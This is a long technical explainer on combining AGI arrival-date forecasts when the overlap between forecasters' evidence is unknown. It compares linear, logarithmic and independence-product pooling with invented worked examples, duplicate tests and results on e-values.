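# Pooling AGI forecasts when the dependence between forecasters is unknown

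## Why the overlap between AGI forecasters is unknown, and why it matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do all, or nearly all, of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, and nobody knows whether or when such a system will arrive. Many people still forecast the date, including company executives, academic researchers, professional forecasters, and small research groups that build models of AI progress. Anyone who wants to plan around the date has to combine these forecasts into one.

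A careful AGI forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides the future into years or longer spans and assigns a probability to each, and to "never", so that the total is one. Few forecasters publish the full list. In February 2026, Metaculus, a website that averages its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts from five groups of experts. Those figures are only two points on a distribution, so the reader has to estimate the rest.

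A pooling rule is a function that turns several forecasters' distributions into one distribution or a set of them. The right rule depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If five people reach similar dates from separate bodies of evidence, their agreement strongly supports those dates, but if they all read the same report, it may add little to the report itself. Dependence is any statistical link between forecasters' information or errors, given the true date, and correlation is one measure of it. AGI forecasts clearly have some dependence, probably a lot, but there is no way to quantify it.

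### Where the shared evidence comes from

Much of the data that AGI forecasters share comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the technical companion to a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, extends this trend in the first of its methods for estimating when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of such extrapolations, Ramez Naam observes that other famous charts of a coming takeoff often use the same concept and data.

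Updates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, show the effect on published dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the METR trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. METR had released a new version of the measure that showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A pool that included both forecasters would have contained two revisions that came largely from the same data series.

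In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that METR's time horizon series was a weak basis for forecasting, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite one would be enough. They added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These should have made their forecasts less dependent on METR's benchmark, though how much less is unknown.

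Members of larger panels also see the same evidence as each other. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast both the arrival of AGI and near-term progress on METR's benchmark in a single wave. The questionnaire therefore presented the benchmark to the whole panel, though this doesn't show that it changed anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

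A single report can also move several forecasters at once. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that would make a company's human researchers dispensable, in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six named the METR report as the biggest source of the change.

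Other forecasters also updated on the same report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a strong update towards shorter timelines, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* collected further examples. If METR's estimate is too high, all of these forecasts are too early, and outsiders would have difficulty finding out. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, OpenAI used a similar metric on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress, as reported in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

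Forecasters also see each other's numbers. Lifland and colleagues used a toy model of Tom Davidson's as one of their inputs. Davidson, writing a week later, had read their forecast and said he was less bullish than they seemed to be about AI progress feeding on itself. Forecasting groups also share members. Lifland helped to lead Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose AGI estimate 80,000 Hours lists as one of its five expert views, and he also worked on AI 2027. Mother Jones calls the community that worries most about extreme AI risk a small world. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), a theoretical study, describes the general problem that when experts exchange information before they report, each report may already combine information from several of them.

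None of this shows how large the overlap is. Counting citations would measure it poorly, because two people can cite the same report and learn different amounts from it. Mowshowitz complained that many of those who moved their dates in November were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. A forecaster who had already used that evidence would have learned much less from the report.

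### Why nobody can estimate the dependence

In most fields, statisticians can estimate the dependence between forecasters from their track records. Suppose ten economists have forecast inflation every quarter for thirty years. A statistician can compare their forecasts with the outcomes and estimate a covariance matrix, a table of how much each forecaster's errors vary and how far each pair's errors move together. The statistician can then use the matrix to calculate good weights for the forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts, says that some dependence among probability forecasts is extremely likely and can seriously affect the combined distribution. Estimating the matrix is the crucial step in one of the main ways of allowing for this dependence.

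The covariance matrix of ten forecasters' errors has 55 separate entries, and there are no AGI outcomes from which to estimate them. Even the arrival of AGI would not help much, because it would supply only one error for each forecaster. If nine of the ten forecasts turned out to be ten years too late, we could not tell from that one event whether the forecasters had shared evidence, or whether their evidence was separate and AGI came surprisingly early.

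In Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), each forecaster has an information set made up of data, expertise, theories and assumptions. The best possible pool is the distribution of the outcome conditional on everything the forecasters reported. Computing it requires the joint distribution of the forecasts and the outcome, which is unknown for AGI forecasts. The related term "information structure", used below, means the joint distribution of the outcome and all forecasters' signals, which determines how their information overlaps.

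Finance has faced a milder version of this problem. Levy and Razin's *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures* cites the rating agency Moody's, which had to rate bundles of mortgages without meaningful data on defaults. Moody's acknowledged that this made it "impossible to develop empirical default correlation measures". The problem is milder for mortgages because they eventually default in large numbers, which provides data. Levy and Razin also point out, and this is worse for AGI forecasting, that even someone who knew every forecaster's signal and how reliable each source was on its own could not work out the dependence from that. Full disclosure of everyone's reasoning would be useful for other reasons, but the dependence would still be unknown.

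All the substitutes for a track record are unsatisfying. One is to score the same people on related questions that have already resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions), AI experts, the general public and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly faster progress. Errors in the same direction across such different groups are a strong hint of dependence. But these errors concern benchmarks and products over eighteen months, and applying the same correlation to forecasts of AGI's arrival date assumes that the same blind spots affect both. 80,000 Hours doubts that even skill carries over from near-term events to radically novel ones. AI forecasters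 now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists how their success declines on other kinds of question as something still to be learned.

Watching whether forecasts move together is another substitute for measuring their overlap, but it is misleading. Two forecasters with entirely separate evidence will tend to move in the same direction if both are tracking the truth, just as two thermometers in one room rise together when the room gets warmer. The dependence that matters for pooling is whatever link remains between the forecasts once the true date is fixed, and the true date is unknown.

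One could also ask the forecasters what information they share. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the forecasts alone are not enough but a further question helps. Experts forecast the sum of several independent signals. Each expert sees one private signal and one common signal that everybody sees, and reports their sum. Suppose two experts both report 3. The true total is 3 if the common signal is 3 and both private signals are 0, but it is 6 if the common signal is 0 and both private signals are 3. With many experts, no rule that uses only the reports can guarantee more than a vanishing improvement over ignoring them. But if one expert also predicts another's report, that prediction equals the common signal, and the total can be calculated exactly from it and the reports. This would be harder to apply to AGI,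 because the experts in the model all know the joint distribution of the signals, while AGI forecasters would have to guess it.

Differences in definition make all of this harder. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence as 2042. When the survey asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey team could not fully explain this 56-year gap.

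The Metaculus question requires robotic abilities but, as 80,000 Hours points out, not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The AI Futures group forecasts the arrival of AI researchers and of AIs that could do all white-collar work. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, which tracks individuals who have forecast more than once, warns that everyone has a different definition. Forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can therefore give different dates, and matching dates can be a coincidence. Any correlation calculated across such forecasts would partly reflect how forecasters define AGI.

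### Three pooling rules and an invented example

The prior is the pooler's distribution over AGI dates before seeing any forecaster's evidence. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. A sharper forecast is more useful if it is calibrated, but the danger in pooling is that the result may be sharper than the evidence supports.

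Write p₁(t), p₂(t), …, pₙ(t) for the probabilities that n forecasters give to a date range t, and p₀(t) for the prior. The linear pool is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, date by date, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that are not negative and sum to one:

L(t) = w₁ p₁(t) + w₂ p₂(t) + … + wₙ pₙ(t)

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the same probabilities. Geometric means of probabilities do not in general sum to one across the dates, so a constant Z rescales them:

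G(t) = p₁(t)^w₁ × p₂(t)^w₂ × … × pₙ(t)^wₙ ÷ Z

The independence product is the Bayesian combination that treats each forecast as separate evidence. It multiplies the forecasts and divides by the prior n − 1 times, again with a rescaling constant:

I(t) = p₁(t) × p₂(t) × … × pₙ(t) ÷ [p₀(t)^(n − 1) × Z]

Each forecaster started from the prior and adjusted it for her own evidence, so a plain product of n forecasts would include the prior n times. The division removes the extra n − 1 copies. Levy and Razin prove that the result is the only rational answer if the forecasters share the prior and their signals are independent given the truth.

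The example below illustrates every rule in later sections. It has four date ranges and three forecasters, who all mean the same thing by AGI. A expects it soon, B expects it nearly as soon, and C is sceptical. All the numbers are invented. The pools in the lower rows weight the forecasters equally where the rule uses weights.

| | 2027–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2050 | Later or never | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
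| Prior | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Forecaster B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Linear pool | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.208 | 0.48 |
| Independence product | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.857 |

The two averaging rules nearly agree on the probability of arrival by 2035. The independence product gives 0.857, which is higher than any of the three forecasts but not necessarily a mistake. For 2027–2030, A's evidence multiplied the prior probability by 4, B's multiplied it by 3 and C's halved it. If those are three separate bodies of evidence, the factors multiply to 6, which raises the prior from 0.10 to 0.60 before rescaling. Likewise, a doctor who gets positive results from two unrelated tests should be more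 confident than if she had only one of them.

But suppose that B has no evidence of her own and has only seen a blurred version of A's. Then B's forecast adds nothing to A's. If C's evidence is still separate, the right combination is the independence product of A's and C's forecasts, which gives a 0.60 probability of AGI by 2035. Or suppose that C has seen everything A and B have seen, and more. Then C's forecast of 0.20 is the right answer as it stands. The same forecasts can support 0.20, 0.60 or 0.857, depending on how the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which the forecasts don't show.

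Assuming that errors are independent has embarrassed forecasters before. Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight was among the more cautious about a Clinton victory in the 2016 US presidential election. Levy and Razin report that, on the eve of the election, Silver calculated that his model would have put her chances at 99.8% if it had treated polling errors in different states as independent.

Frongillo and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that linear pooling suits redundant information and logarithmic pooling suits independent sources. To apply it, one has to know whether the forecasters' information is redundant or independent.

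### The duplicate test

The simplest way to test how a pooling rule handles hidden overlap is to add duplicate forecasts. If two more people read A's forecast and published exact copies under their own names, the pool in the example would have five members but no more evidence. The right combination of A, B and C would stay the same, so any change in the pooled result would be an error.

| | By 2035, before | By 2035, after | Likeliest range, before | Likeliest range, after |
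|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.283 | 0.310 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Independence product | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.428 | 0.796 |

Duplicates distort the results of all three rules, but in different ways. They can make a pool more certain than the evidence allows, and they can move it towards the duplicated view by giving that view more weight. The last two columns help to separate these effects by showing the probability of each pool's most likely date range. Under the independence product, that probability nearly doubles, and the probability of "later or never" falls from about 3% to 0.02%. The two averaging rules stay about as spread out as they were, and the probability of the logarithmic pool's most likely range falls slightly, but both shift towards A by eight or nine percentage points.

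Pooling three copies of A, without B and C, shows false narrowing by itself. The linear and logarithmic pools both return A's distribution unchanged, with 0.70 on arrival by 2035, because their weights sum to one. The independence product returns 0.99. If A is calibrated, events to which it assigns 0.70 happen 70% of the time, but someone relying on the product would be almost certain of each one.

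False movement, where copies of a forecast shift the pool without adding evidence, is harder to prevent. With ten copies of A alongside B and C, the linear pool gives a 0.65 probability that AGI arrives by 2035, and more copies bring it closer to A's 0.70. It can never exceed A's figure, which is a real protection, but by then B and C have almost no influence. The independence product has no such limit, and further copies push it towards certainty that AGI will arrive in 2027–2030, the range that A's evidence favours most strongly over the prior.

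A rule may therefore prevent false narrowing without preventing false movement, which can matter as much to someone reading AGI forecasts. If a linear pool had counted the six people who wrote the November update separately, it would have moved sharply towards 2027 after METR's report while staying suitably wide. A reader could not have told from its width that much of the change came from one document.

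Real overlap seldom produces exact copies, which would be easy to spot and delete. A and B in the example have similar distributions, perhaps because they read the same report, or perhaps because they reached the same conclusion for separate reasons. Merging them would be right if they relied on the same report, but would discard useful corroboration if their reasons were separate.

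## Averaging the probabilities: what linear pooling protects against

Someone who cannot tell whether A and B reached their dates independently can still average their probabilities. The average will usually differ from what a person with all the evidence would believe. But it has several useful properties that hold however the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and most can be proved in a line or two of algebra.

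### Agreement and loss

For any date range, a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest probabilities the forecasters gave. This is why the pool returned identical copies of A unchanged, a property that *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) lists as unanimity. Returning the shared forecast is right if ten forecasters agree because they all read one report and judged it well, but far too cautious if they read ten separate reports, because the linear pool can never be more confident about a date range than the most confident forecaster.

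The pool also has a guarantee about its score. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, 0.69 for someone who gave the outcome 50%, and 2.30 for someone who gave it 10%. The pool's probability for any date range is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

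L(t) ≥ wᵢ pᵢ(t), and therefore −ln L(t) ≤ −ln pᵢ(t) + ln(1/wᵢ)

With equal weights, the last term is ln n, so the pool's loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln n, whoever that forecaster turns out to be. With three forecasters, the difference is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, so the pool gives the true date range at least a third of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. This bound depends only on the published probabilities, so it holds however the forecasters arrived at them.

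The pool's log loss also never exceeds the forecasters' average log loss, which is the expected loss from picking one of them at random. This is because minus the logarithm is a convex function, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The table gives the losses in the running example.

| If AGI arrives in | A | B | C | Average of A, B, C | Linear pool | Independence product |
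|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 2031–2035 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 2036–2050 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| Later or never | 2.30 | 1.90 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.53 | 3.62 |

The linear pool's loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 0.61, which happens if AGI arrives after 2050 or never. The independence product beats all three forecasters if AGI arrives by 2035, but if AGI arrives after 2050 or never, the product's loss is 2.70 more than C's and well above even A's.

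The ln n guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares the pool only with individual forecasters. The pool can do much worse than someone who has seen all their evidence. The guarantee also weakens as the panel grows. With 100 forecasters the bound is 4.61, so the pool might give the true date only a hundredth of the probability that the best forecaster gave it.

This matters less in repeated forecasting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) describes a decision-maker who sees experts forecast many events in turn and tries to match whichever expert does best overall. If the decision-maker multiplies each expert's weight after each event by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome, the inequality above applies to the whole sequence, and the total extra loss is still at most ln n. Over a thousand events, the average extra loss per event is negligible. AGI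 arrives at most once, so the whole loss could fall on a single forecast.

### How wide the pool is

Drawing a date from the linear pool is the same as picking a forecaster at random, according to the weights, and drawing a date from her distribution. The date is uncertain for two reasons, because each forecaster is unsure and because the forecasters differ. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the pooled mean μ is the weighted average of the means, and, as *Forecast combinations* sets out, the pooled variance is

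σ² = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²

Suppose one forecaster has a normal distribution centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and another has one centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 8. With equal weights, the pooled mean is 2037. The variances average (16 + 64) ÷ 2 = 40, and each mean is 3 years from 2037, which adds 3² = 9. The pooled variance is therefore 49, which gives a standard deviation of 7 years.

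A spread of 7 years is wide enough however the two forecasters' errors are correlated, provided that both state their uncertainty accurately and neither tends to be early or late. Under those assumptions, their mean dates typically miss the truth by 4 and 8 years. The average of the two dates typically misses by about 4.5 years if their errors are unrelated and by 6 if they are perfectly correlated, and no correlation can make the typical miss larger than 6.

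The same reasoning works for any number of forecasters. By convexity, the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. So if every forecaster's stated variance is at least as large as her expected squared error, the average of the variances is at least as large as the expected squared error of the pooled date. The disagreement term can only add to this. The pool is then conservative, in that its variance is no smaller than its errors warrant, but it is often underconfident.

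Engineers who track aircraft or vehicles with many sensors face a similar problem, because they seldom know how the sensors' errors are related. In *Some Statistic and Information-theoretic Results on Arithmetic Average Density Fusion*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2021) rank several ways of combining such estimates by their stated variance. Multiplying normal distributions gives a result narrower than any of the inputs. In the example, its standard deviation is 3.6 years, less than the more confident forecaster's 4. Averaging gives a much wider result, and covariance union can give one wider still. Covariance union adds each source's stated variance to the squared distance between its mean and the pooled mean, then uses the largest total as the pooled variance. In the example, that total is 64 + 9 = 73, which gives a standard deviation of 8.5 years. Li and colleagues recommend covariance union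 for cases where perhaps only one source's stated uncertainty can be trusted.

Averaging helps with overconfidence only if the forecasters' mistakes have led them to different dates, and AGI forecasters may well have made the same mistakes. If two people have both read too much into one benchmark and each submits 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, the linear pool has the same mean and standard deviation. *Forecast combinations* cites Hora, who found that averaging can improve calibration when forecasters are overconfident, since disagreement widens the pool. It also cites work by Jose and others showing that a linear pool of overconfident and similar experts may remain overconfident.

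The variance formula requires each forecaster to put all her probability on actual dates. A forecaster who gives 10% to "never" has no mean date. A pooler can condition on AGI arriving, but with the linear pool the result depends on whether this is done before or after pooling.

### Merging dates and updating on news

Some AGI forecasters publish a probability for every year, and others say only how likely AGI is by 2035. With the linear pool, merging the years before averaging gives the same probability as merging them afterward. Forecasters A, B and C give 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 to arrival by 2035, which average to 0.50. The pool's probabilities for the two ranges up to 2035 are 0.25 each, which also add up to 0.50.

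The independence product fails this test. On the four date ranges it gives 0.857 for arrival by 2035. If a pooler first reduces each forecast to "by 2035 or not", the same rule gives

(0.70 × 0.60 × 0.20 ÷ 0.25²) ÷ [(0.70 × 0.60 × 0.20 ÷ 0.25²) + (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ 0.75²)] = 0.887

The results differ because the evidence does not bear equally on all dates within a range. A's evidence multiplied the prior probability of 2027–2030 by 4 and that of 2031–2035 by 2. Merging the ranges replaces these with a single factor of 2.8, and multiplying three forecasters' merged factors is not the same as multiplying their separate factors and then merging. Merging also changes the independence assumption, since signals that are independent given the exact date range may not be independent given only whether AGI arrived by 2035. The logarithmic pool has the same defect, but its result changes only from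 0.48 to 0.49.

Neyman reports that Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 that only linear pooling satisfies both unanimity and a related property, that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. In outline, suppose a rule pools the forecasters' probabilities for any event with the same function f. The probabilities of two separate date ranges must add up to the probability of the combined range, so f applied to a sum must equal the sum of the f's. For probabilities, this makes f a weighted sum, and unanimity requires the weights to add to one.

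Not everyone wants this property. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who pools the opinions of two professors and also asks them whether Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial. He will stop taking seriously any professor who gives this a positive probability. If he pools only their answers to the question he cares about, he loses this reason for distrusting one of them. Likewise, an AGI forecaster might give a sensible-looking probability of 0.50 for AGI by 2035 but put all of it on a single month. It is better to read the full distributions and choose the weights before averaging. But if the weights depend on details of the distributions, merging the dates before choosing the weights can change the result.

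Another problem is that the result depends on whether we update on news before or after pooling. Suppose that 2030 ends without AGI, and everyone removes 2027–2030 from their distribution and rescales the rest. The probabilities of arrival by 2035 become 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.16 for C, with an average of 0.36. But if we pool the original forecasts and then remove 2027–2030 from the pool, we get 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. The second figure is lower because C, who thought early arrival unlikely, gains weight in the pool when AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030.

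*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites O'Hagan and others for the result that no pooling formula can meet two conditions at once, unless it simply adopts one forecaster's distribution. The first is that merging dates before or after pooling gives the same answer, and the second is that updating before or after pooling gives the same answer. Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, thought critics made too much of such inconsistencies, since a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and need not behave like one. Anyone updating a linear pool yearly still has to choose whether to update before or after pooling, and keep to that order.

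### Averaging evidence instead of opinions

The strongest mathematical support for averaging under unknown dependence comes from hypothesis testing. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) studies a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, the claim under test. An e-variable is a non-negative quantity, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is the number it takes in a particular case. We can think of an e-value as the amount a gambler ends up with after staking 1 unit at odds that are no better than fair if the null is true. If the null is true, her chance of multiplying her money by c or more is at most 1/c, so a large e-value is a reason to doubt the null.

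The standard example is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under a rival hypothesis than under the null. Ramdas and Wang (2024) show in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that betting by this ratio makes the gambler's money grow fastest if the rival hypothesis is true. In the running example, let the null be that AGI arrives after 2050 or never, and the rival that it arrives in 2027–2030. A's evidence multiplied the rival's prior probability by 4 and divided the null's by 4, so A's ratio is 16. B's ratio is 8 and C's is 0.5. The average of the three ratios is about 8.2 and their product is 64.

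The average is safe because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whatever the dependence. An average of e-variables therefore still has an expected value of at most 1. A product of dependent e-variables can have a higher one. Suppose that A's bet pays 16 with probability 1/16 and otherwise nothing, and B has copied it. The product of their results is 256 with probability 1/16 and otherwise 0, so its expected value is 16. Treating that product as an e-value would greatly overstate the evidence against a true hypothesis.

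Vovk and Wang also prove that no other symmetric rule is more useful than the plain average. A symmetric rule ignores the order of the forecasters, and the result applies to those that turn e-values into an e-value under every possible dependence. Whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high. Below 1 a rule can sometimes beat the average, but such results are no evidence against the null. More generally, for every such rule there is some λ between 0 and 1 for which λ + (1 − λ) × (the average) is always at least as large.

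The proof for results above 1 constructs a dependence under which any rule that gives more than the average fails. Suppose a rule turned 16, 8 and 0.5 into 10 rather than their average, 8.2. Suppose also that, if the null is true, the three forecasters receive those values in random order with probability 1/8.2, and otherwise all receive 0. Each forecaster's expected value is then 1, as it should be. But the rule gives 10 with probability 1/8.2, so its expected value is at least 1.2 and it no longer produces an e-value. This dependence is very contrived, since all three bets fail together about 88% of the time. The theorem has to cover it because it allows any dependence, and a pooler who could rule out such cases might do better than averaging.

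The result does not require symmetry. Wang extended it to unequal weights, proving that every safe rule gives at most a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1. Clerico (2025) gives a short proof in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*.

Multiplication can extract more from the evidence when its assumptions hold. If the e-variables are independent, their product is valid, and when all the e-values are at least 1, no other valid rule gives a higher result. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) points out that a product can exceed the strongest single piece of evidence, which an average never can. Multiplication can also be valid without full independence. Ramdas and Wang describe laboratories that report in order, each making sure that its e-value is valid given all the earlier results, and these e-values can be multiplied too. AGI forecasters could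 in principle do the same by publishing only what their own evidence adds to everyone else's, but in practice they publish their whole opinion, including whatever they learned from each other.

The size of the error from multiplying varies with the kind of dependence. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) considers products of likelihood ratios that accumulate over successive rounds of data. If the expected product of a single round's ratios is above 1, the error grows exponentially. At 1.1 per round, the expected value reaches nearly 10 after 24 rounds, when it should still be 1. Some kinds of negative dependence instead make the product too cautious.

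For AGI forecasts, the linear pool averages each forecaster's probability for a date range divided by the prior probability, which *Combining Evidence* (2022) calls the relative belief ratio. For 2027–2030, these ratios are 4, 3 and 0.5. Their average is 2.5, and multiplying that by the prior of 0.10 gives the linear pool's 0.25. The pool does not average the ratios of 16, 8 and 0.5 between the two hypotheses. Their average is 8.2, while the pool implies a ratio of 4.6 between the same hypotheses.

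If a forecaster starts from the shared prior and updates correctly, her relative belief ratio for a date range has an expected value of 1 before she sees her evidence, because she can't expect the evidence to raise or lower her probability on average. The ratio is therefore an e-value against the hypothesis that her evidence has nothing to do with that date range specifically. The linear pool keeps this property under any dependence between forecasters. With a prior of 0.10 on 2027–2030, the pool would reach 0.40 or more at most a quarter of the time. Giving some weight to the constant 1 in the theorem amounts to including the prior in the pool as an extra forecaster.

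This guarantee against false alarms depends on a condition that AGI forecasters may not meet. Statisticians design e-variables to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null, but nobody has designed AGI forecasters to meet that condition, and they start from different priors and may update badly. The theorem also applies to one date range at a time and doesn't cover rules that rescale their results to sum to one, so it can't be used to show that the linear pool is better than the logarithmic pool. It limits how often evidence misleads, which doesn't by itself make a forecast accurate.

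### Duplicates, outliers and better-informed forecasters

Duplicate forecasts can still move the pool despite the guarantees above. They also weaken the loss guarantee for the people they outnumber. With ten copies of A alongside B and C, the pool can do at most 0.18 worse than A, but up to 2.48 worse than C. C loses most of her protection even if she is the only person with separate evidence.

Averaging also gives some probability to everything that any forecaster considers possible, whereas a geometric mean keeps only what they all consider possible (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Second Order Statistics Analysis and Comparison between Arithmetic and Geometric Average Fusion*). The linear pool's loss is therefore finite as long as one forecaster gave the outcome some chance. But a small pooled probability may come almost entirely from one person. If nine forecasters give AGI next year a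 0.1% chance and a tenth gives it 30%, the pooled probability is 3.1%, and 97% of that comes from the tenth forecaster, so someone who spends money to prepare for a 3% risk is in effect relying on her judgment.

*Forecast combinations* describes a remedy, the trimmed opinion pool, which drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before averaging. In the running example, it would leave only B. Trimming can remove a crank's forecast, but when most forecasters have read the same reports, it may instead remove the only forecast based on other sources.

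The variance formula treats all disagreement as uncertainty, which is a mistake if one forecaster knows more than the others. If C has all of A's and B's evidence and more, the pool should give C's probability of 0.20 for arrival by 2035, but A's and B's forecasts raise it to 0.50. Under C's distribution, using the pool instead of C's forecast adds a modest 0.23 to the expected log loss, while using the independence product adds 1.31.

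### Weighting groups of similar forecasters

The natural way to deal with duplicates is to sort the forecasters into groups that seem to share evidence, average within each group, and then average the groups equally. If A and B form one group and C another, A and B each get a quarter of the weight and C gets half. The probability of arrival by 2035 falls from 0.50 to 0.425. Adding two more copies of A to the first group raises it only to 0.44, and further copies can never raise it above 0.45.

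The result is still a linear pool, so all the properties above still hold with the new weights, as long as the pooler settles the groups before looking at the forecasts. The loss guarantee tightens to ln 2 (0.69) relative to C, who is outside the larger group, and loosens to ln 4 (1.39) relative to A or B, who are in it.

This only works if the groups are right, because the result depends on them. Grouping B with C and leaving A alone gives 0.55, while grouping A with C gives 0.525. *Forecast combinations* describes several ways to find redundant forecasts, including clustering algorithms and a method that excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated. Someone pooling AGI forecasts has no past errors to use in these methods. They could cluster the forecasts themselves, but that would also group people who agreed for separate reasons.

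Grouping by known sources is more defensible, but it still takes a lot of judgement. The six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's November update could reasonably count as one group, and Tom Davidson and Samotsvety might belong with them because of their links to the group. If the pooler groups people by whether they rely on METR's data, most of the panel may end up in one group, and a single sceptic who ignores METR could receive half the total weight. In the running example, C contributes 62% of the pool's probability on "later or never" under equal weights, and 76% when A and B are grouped. Protecting the pool against duplicates therefore makes it depend more on any forecaster who stands alone.

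## Logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one

In the duplicate test, the logarithmic pool returned identical forecasts unchanged, as the linear pool did, so both suit forecasters who all know the same thing. The independence product suits independent sources. The rule of thumb that Frongillo and colleagues mention is therefore misleading, because it recommends linear pooling for redundant information and logarithmic pooling for independent sources. People may confuse the logarithmic pool with the independence product because both multiply probabilities, but the exponents add up to one in the logarithmic pool and to n in the product.

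### From the independence product to the logarithmic pool

Let eᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) ÷ p₀(t) be the factor by which forecaster i's evidence changed the prior probability of date range t. Before rescaling, the two rules are

Independence product: p₀(t) × e₁(t) × e₂(t) × … × eₙ(t)

Logarithmic pool: p₀(t) × e₁(t)^w₁ × e₂(t)^w₂ × … × eₙ(t)^wₙ

For 2027–2030, the three forecasters' factors of 4, 3 and 0.5 multiply to 6. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the prior by only the cube root of 6, or 1.82. This raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.18, or 0.208 after rescaling. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret the pool as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas multiplying the factors would add it up.

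Because the weights sum to one, the prior enters the logarithmic pool exactly once and cancels out of the formula that expresses the pool in terms of the forecasts. A pooler can therefore calculate the pool without knowing what prior the forecasters started from. Calculating the independence product does require the prior, which AGI forecasters rarely state.

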